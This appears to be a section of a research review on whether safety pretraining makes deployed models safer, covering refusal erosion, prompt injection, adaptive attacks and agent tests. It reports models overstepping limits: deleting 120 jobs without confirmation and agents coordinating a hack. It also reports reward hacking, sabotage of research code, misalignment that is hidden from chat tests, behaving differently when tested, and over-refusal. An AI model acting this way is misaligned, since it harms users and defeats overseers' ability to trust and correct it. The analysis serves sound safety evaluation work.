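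Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed close to their post-training levels, with no sign of the reversion that Ji and colleagues predicted. But the untreated models were stable too, so the test doesn't show that what the models learned in pretraining was especially durable.

The row on misbehaving AI throughout pretraining fits the general claim less well. That model should have been the hardest to correct, but it ended up better behaved than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as the models trained on 4chan text responded better to correction. Pretraining therefore seems to affect how a model responds to later training, but not always in a way that preserves what it learned.

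Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of personality traits such as narcissism. All of the models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and none of the pretraining data consistently helped.

Other improvements in training may also make the gain unnecessary. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, weren't trained on the added documents, yet they chose the misaligned action only 8% and 13% of the time under the same instruction. They differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that the 34% baseline is easy to beat.

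The post-training was also a weak test of whether the documents' effect lasts, because its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the documents were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, which is now common at leading developers. Their evaluation had the model choose between two described actions rather than continue a hateful post, so the result makes it more plausible that the gain from safe suffixes would persist but doesn't measure whether it does.

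### What the model learns last

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents only at the end of pretraining worked about as well after post-training as spreading ten times as many throughout. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) examined this final stretch more closely in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters that had so far been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. All six then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO for general helpfulness.

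One kind was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. It resembles unsafe prefixes with safe suffixes more than plain refusals do, but the model trained on it as ordinary text, and no judge compared candidates.

After instruction tuning, the model that had finished on safety text refused no more harmful requests than the one that had finished on web text. The difference appeared in what they lost next. If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, its erosion is

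E = R(after instruction tuning) − R(after the next stage).

| Next stage and test | Erosion, web text last | Erosion, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| DPO, XSTest unsafe questions | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic, average | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

In the reinforcement learning run, both models learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, so the safety-trained model didn't keep its refusals by learning less. Text about the principles an AI should follow gave no consistent protection, although it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, and mathematical text gave no protection at all.

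This persistence differs from the kind Tice and colleagues found. The safety text made no visible difference to refusals after instruction tuning, but it affected how many remained after DPO. A developer who compared the two models before DPO would have judged them equivalent.

The model that finished on safety text kept its tendency to refuse, which isn't quite the same as becoming safer. It also refused more harmless requests than the other model, and their answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a separate classifier.

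Lu and colleagues then found that another 500 million tokens of web text undid the protection from the safety text. They gave two models the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three benchmarks. When it came first, DPO lowered refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as much as in models that had seen no safety text.

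In the timing study, Sam and colleagues kept their interventions until the end of pretraining, so all their treated models finished on safety data, whether it had begun at 0%, 20% or 60%. So did Korbak and colleagues' tagged models and Tice and colleagues' models with documents throughout. An early start may still help, since Korbak and colleagues' model with tags from the beginning did better than those that got them late. But none of these experiments shows that the effect of early safety training lasts if the developer then stops. Lu and colleagues tested this on a small scale, and the protection didn't last.

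The benefit of the final stretch also seems to depend on the share of safety text in training, rather than the number of tokens. After 49 billion tokens of earlier training, the 500 million tokens were about 1% of what the model had seen, and they reduced erosion by 9.1 points on average. After 504 billion tokens, the benefit was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so it may have been zero. After about 4 trillion tokens, it was 0.5 points. The benefit was also close to zero when the researchers kept the earlier training at 49 billion tokens but shortened the final stretch to 5 million.

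The target text in Tan and colleagues' main run was only about 0.003% of their base model's likely pretraining data, well below the smallest share that Lu and colleagues tried. If Lu and colleagues' curve holds at that share, almost no protection would remain.

However, the two methods aren't equivalent per token. Tan and colleagues' updates also push the model away from bad continuations, and the training changed how it continued unsafe text. A change that large might survive later training even if a slight one wouldn't. But the run ended on safety data, which is the most favourable place for it in training. A developer who used the method early and then returned to ordinary text would have more reason to worry about losing the gain.

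The missing experiment would apply the same instruction tuning to three models from Tan and colleagues: the original base model, the version with more next-token training and the safety-trained version. It would then fine-tune all three on GSM8K and repeat the tests on unsafe prefixes after each stage. This would take little compute, since Sam and colleagues needed about four GPUs for four hours to fine-tune a slightly larger model.

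## What safer continuations show about a deployed model

Suppose that someone ran this experiment and the gain on unsafe prefixes survived every stage. A developer might then conclude that the released model does less harm. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The safe rate tracks how safe the continuations really are.
2. The gain survives later training.
3. The inputs a deployed model receives resemble the test prefixes.
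4. When the model does harm, the harm shows in a short piece of text.
5. Nobody adapts their inputs to the model.

Judge errors make the safe rate an imperfect measure, and Tan and colleagues haven't tested whether their gain persists after later training. Safer continuations are also stronger evidence of safety for some deployed products than for others.

Testing continuations of harmful text is a fairly good way to judge the safety of a base model that suggests the next few words of a forum post, because the inputs are half-finished posts, any harm is in the suggested words, and most people typing a post aren't trying to break the model. It works badly for an assistant that reads web pages, runs commands and talks to strangers, some of whom want it to misbehave.

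### What people send to an assistant

The test prefixes are raw web text that contains swearing. An assistant receives its input in a conversation format that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. Most of that input contains no abuse, even when something else is wrong with it.

A user might politely ask for help with a letter that will make the family down the street want to move away. The harm lies in what the user wants to do. The request contains no curse words, so the document filter would drop it, and a judge might well call it safe. Training on unsafe prefixes helped only a little with the direct requests in XSTest, so a good score on profane web pages is a poor guide to how a model will handle a request like this.

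In long chats, harm can build up over many turns that each look harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, includes two tests on elections. In one, the model received 300 single requests that broke the company's rules, and it gave no harmful answers. In the other, simulated users escalated step by step through twelve scenarios, such as cloning the voices of elected officials. The model responded appropriately in 91% of 120 conversations, with a margin of four points. The two tests cover different material, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length. But a model that gives no harmful answers to single requests can still respond inappropriately in a longer conversation.

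The same model can also behave differently in different products. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5's responses appropriate 69% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product). On Anthropic's own chat site, which has a system prompt, the rate was 90%. Both figures have a margin of error of nine percentage points.

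A retrieved document may look most like an unsafe prefix. If an assistant searches for parking rules and finds the forum post that calls a family vermin, it has hateful text in its context, as a base model does in the test. But it has to answer a question about parking, not continue the post. A more serious danger is prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions for the assistant, such as an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The planted instruction can be polite, and training on safe suffixes doesn't teach a model whose instructions to follow.

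Prefilled answers are closer to unsafe prefixes, but some developers no longer allow them. According to Anthropic, outside users generally can't supply a partial reply to Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still prefill its answers, so the test prefixes are more relevant to open models than to these Claude models.

### An example with invented traffic

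A safety gain on unsafe prefixes reduces total harm more when those prefixes make up more of the traffic. In an example with invented shares, a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which one per cent contain harmful-looking text for it to continue and another one per cent are plain harmful requests. We can take the unsafe rates from Tan and colleagues' results on RedPajama prefixes and on the unsafe XSTest questions.

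| Input | Number | Unsafe outputs, base model | Unsafe outputs, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-looking text | 100 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| Plain harmful requests | 100 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
| Both | 200 | 92.5 | 57.6 |

Harm from the two groups falls by about 38%, compared with 79% on prefixes alone. If w_p is the share of inputs with harmful-looking text and w_r the share of harmful requests, the reduction is

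(25.4 · w_p + 9.5 · w_r) / (32.0 · w_p + 60.5 · w_r).

The reduction is 19% with ten times as many requests as prefixes, and 69% with ten times as many prefixes as requests. The same formula also accounts for differences in severity, because weighting each harmful answer to a request ten times as heavily has the same effect as having ten times as many requests.

The example leaves out the other 9,800 inputs, which look harmless. If just 0.5% of them lead to harm and the training doesn't change that, they add 49 harmful outputs to both columns, and the total reduction falls from 38% to 25%.

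The example also assumes that both models were released without post-training. Post-training would probably teach them to refuse most plain requests. Suppose it cut the unsafe rate on requests to 1% for both models and left the rates on prefixes unchanged. Total unsafe outputs from the two groups would then fall from 33 to 7.6, a reduction of 77%, and the method would look much better. But if post-training also made the two models equally safe on prefixes, the method would have no remaining benefit. The shares and the post-training rates both have to be measured, which a developer with access to its own traffic could do.

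### Harm by action

Assistants increasingly work as agents, writing commands that software carries out, such as commands to edit a file or send a message. An agent can do harm even when none of the text it writes looks harmful.

Tan and colleagues' safety score J_safe(y) depends only on the text y. The harm an agent does, H(y, s), also depends on the state of the world s, including what the files contain, who owns them and what the user has allowed. A command that deletes a folder is routine if the folder holds temporary files, but the same command is disastrous if it holds the only copy of a hospital's records. J_safe is the same in both cases. Showing the judge the prefix would help only if the prefix contained the relevant facts.

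Anthropic reports that in one test of Claude Opus 5, the conversation included a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. In its private reasoning, the model quoted the reminder, but it treated an earlier instruction to clean up the batch as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. A judge given only the last command would have seen it as routine cleanup.

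Agents have also done much more serious harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

This kind of harm can be hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found three. The company later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

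*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) offers direct evidence that safe behaviour in chat may not carry over to action. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, proceeded as follows:

1. They took a pretrained model and gave it information about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on, and it learned to cheat.
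3. They tested it for other bad behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and, when working as a coding agent, tried to sabotage the code for the paper itself.
4. They gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts and tested it again.

After the safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who ran only the chat-like tests would have thought the problem was solved.

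This result shows that safety training can improve behaviour in the format it uses and leave another format largely unchanged. That fits the weak carry-over from web pages to requests in Tan and colleagues' results, and the step from web pages to running commands is larger. It doesn't show that Tan and colleagues' models have a similar hidden problem, because those models had no training that rewarded cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more diverse safety training was effective against the misalignment.

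A safe rate doesn't show whether a model that caused harm recognised the harm. Anthropic points out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the problem and acts anyway. The model that deleted the 120 jobs seems to have recognised the problem, since it had just quoted the rule.

### Transcripts that have already gone wrong

An agent can face something very similar to an unsafe prefix when the record of its own work shows that it has already started to misbehave. Let h be this record and a the agent's next action. A tester can measure how often the action a continues the misconduct in h, much as Tan and colleagues measure how often y continues the harm in x.

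The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such a test on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. The model worked as an AI research agent in a simulated version of a developer's internal systems. The testers gave it a transcript in which it had apparently begun to compromise a piece of safety research, and measured whether it actively continued. They also checked whether its actions matched its private reasoning.

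| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |

The test is useful partly because models differ widely on it. Claude Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples were independent, its true rate in these scenarios could be as high as about 0.5%. They probably weren't fully independent, since many likely share a scenario.

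The institute warns that the results have substantial limitations. The test covers only sabotage of research, in a limited set of scenarios. The models may also recognise that they are in a test. Claude Opus 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2.8% of the continuation samples, but all the models could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use when asked. A model might behave differently because of this without mentioning it, and could then behave worse in real use.

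Anthropic included a similar idea in its automated audit, which used about 3,200 investigations per model. In 163 scenarios, the tested model takes over from a real session that offered a particularly good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. Other scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. The auditing model can also insert harmful turns written in the tested model's voice, and a separate score records how badly the tested model behaves after them.

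None of the studies covered so far has tested whether training on unsafe prefixes would help a model in these tests. It might, because both tasks involve departing from a bad beginning instead of following it. But the model has to depart in a different way in each. After the hateful forum post, a paragraph about parking permits is harmless. If an agent has planted an error in a safety experiment and then turns to another task, its new text is also harmless, but the error is still there. The agent has to report what happened and, where possible, undo it. Tan and colleagues' judge gives no extra credit for correcting harm, so their training may teach a model to move on when it should fix what it did.

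A good experiment would compare two models that differ only in their training on unsafe prefixes, after turning both into agents in the same way and giving both the same compromised transcripts. The models would need to be larger than Tan and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, which would probably be too weak to do the research tasks.

### Averages and worst cases

A safe rate is an average over a fixed set of prefixes. Let u(x) be the probability of an unsafe continuation after input x. The test estimates

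A = (1/n) · Σ_i u(x_i)

for n prefixes that the researchers chose. Someone who wants a harmful output looks for an input with a high u(x), so the relevant quantity is closer to

W = max over x of u(x).

W can be large even when A is small, because the worst input may be missing from the test set or hidden by the average. If Tan and colleagues' test set held 1,000 prefixes, a 6.6% unsafe rate would mean that 66 of them led to a harmful continuation. The test used greedy continuations, which are the same every time, so anyone who knew one of those 66 prefixes could get the harmful text whenever they wanted.

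A user doesn't need to be a skilled attacker to raise the chance of getting an unsafe continuation, because they can keep regenerating harmless ones. With random sampling, Tan and colleagues' later model with sixteen rollouts was unsafe after 5.4% of unsafe prefixes. If every prefix carried the same risk, ten independent attempts would produce at least one unsafe continuation 43% of the time (1 − 0.946¹⁰). The real figure is lower because risk varies between prefixes, but it is still well above 5.4%.

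Skilled attackers go further and change their inputs in response to what the model does. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and tests for prompt injection with an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards:

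| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

A developer who reported only the average success rate would miss how unevenly attacks succeed across scenarios. The averages for the coding and graphical settings are nearly identical, but a persistent attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one graphical scenario. All the successes in the graphical setting, about 15 of 2,800 attempts, came from that one scenario, where roughly one attempt in thirteen worked.

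These figures may overstate the danger, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and could try repeatedly, up to a limit. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But the figures aren't true worst cases either. The coding attacker had practised against earlier models, and one that practised against Claude Opus 5 itself might have done better.

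Tan and colleagues report no adaptive attack in their safety chapter. Such attacks can matter, since Korbak and colleagues' tagged model became more toxic with each round of provocation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses attack prompts optimised separately for each model. This is the right design because an attack tuned to one model may fail against another for reasons unrelated to safety. A similar test on models trained with safe suffixes would show whether the training removed harmful continuations or only made them harder to reach with ordinary text.

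### Lighter work for later safeguards

Defenders of safety pretraining can accept most of this. They don't need the base model to be safe by itself, because a deployed product has other protections, such as post-training and output filters. They claim that a safer base model leaves less for those protections to prevent.

Suppose a product receives 10,000 unsafe prefixes and has a filter that catches 95% of unsafe continuations. At its rate of 32.0%, the original base model would produce 3,200 unsafe continuations, and the filter would miss 160 of them. The trained model, at 6.6%, would produce 660, and the filter would miss 33. Users would also see blocked answers far less often.

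The calculation assumes that the filter is equally good at catching the remaining harm, which may not be true. Training against a judge removes the harm that the judge can detect, and a filter built from a similar model may miss similar harm. If the filter caught only 80% of the 660 remaining texts, it would miss 132, and most of the benefit would be gone. Text like the sentence about the unlocked back gate could get past both the judge and the filter.

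How much a safer model adds also depends on how strong the other protections are. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection illustrate this, although the models in them differ in many ways besides pretraining:

| Setting and safeguard | Claude Opus 4.8, before and after | Claude Opus 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with a detector for injected instructions | 7.03% → 2.09% | 0.56% → 0.18% |
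| Web browsing, with the detector and a block on dangerous actions | 31.5% → 0.08% | 3.70% → 0% |

In coding, the detector stopped about 70% of successful attacks on each model, so the newer model kept its roughly twelvefold advantage. In browsing, the newer model was far more robust without safeguards, but the combined safeguards stopped almost every attack, so with them the models differed by only one successful attack out of 1,290 attempts. A safer base model therefore helps most where later safeguards are weak or missing, including in open-weight models, whose users can leave out the filters.

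The timing study gives the defenders some support. Its safety interventions still helped after later training, and they didn't seem to reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2% with interventions from the start and 36.1% without any. But the study didn't use judge-scored suffixes, so its results may not apply to them.

Layers can also interact in unexpected ways, so a developer can't work out a product's safety by adding up the scores of its parts. When a safety classifier is triggered, the conversation can pass from Claude Opus 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made the whole system score slightly worse on some measures of alignment, because the older model was less well behaved. The company still considers the system safer overall, since the older model is less able to help someone do serious harm.

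### What each kind of test would support

The tests discussed so far support different conclusions, and a developer could run most of them without repeating the pretraining.

| Evidence | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| A higher safe rate on fixed unsafe prefixes | The base model continues similar web text more safely |
| The same gain after post-training, in conversation format | The assistant handles similar text more safely when a user supplies it |
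| Unsafe rates on a representative sample of real inputs | Users get less harmful text in ordinary use |
| Agent tests, including compromised transcripts | The model does less harm by action in the kinds of task tested |
| Attacks optimised against each model | Attackers of similar skill and budget succeed less often |
| The whole product, with and without safety pretraining | Safety pretraining makes this product safer |

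An improvement on any of these except the last doesn't show that users of the finished product are better off, because later safeguards may already catch the same harm. The whole-product comparison also takes the most resources, because it requires two models with the same post-training and filters, and tests that include long conversations, tool use and adaptive attacks. Continued pretraining would reduce the resources needed, since both models could start from the same checkpoint.
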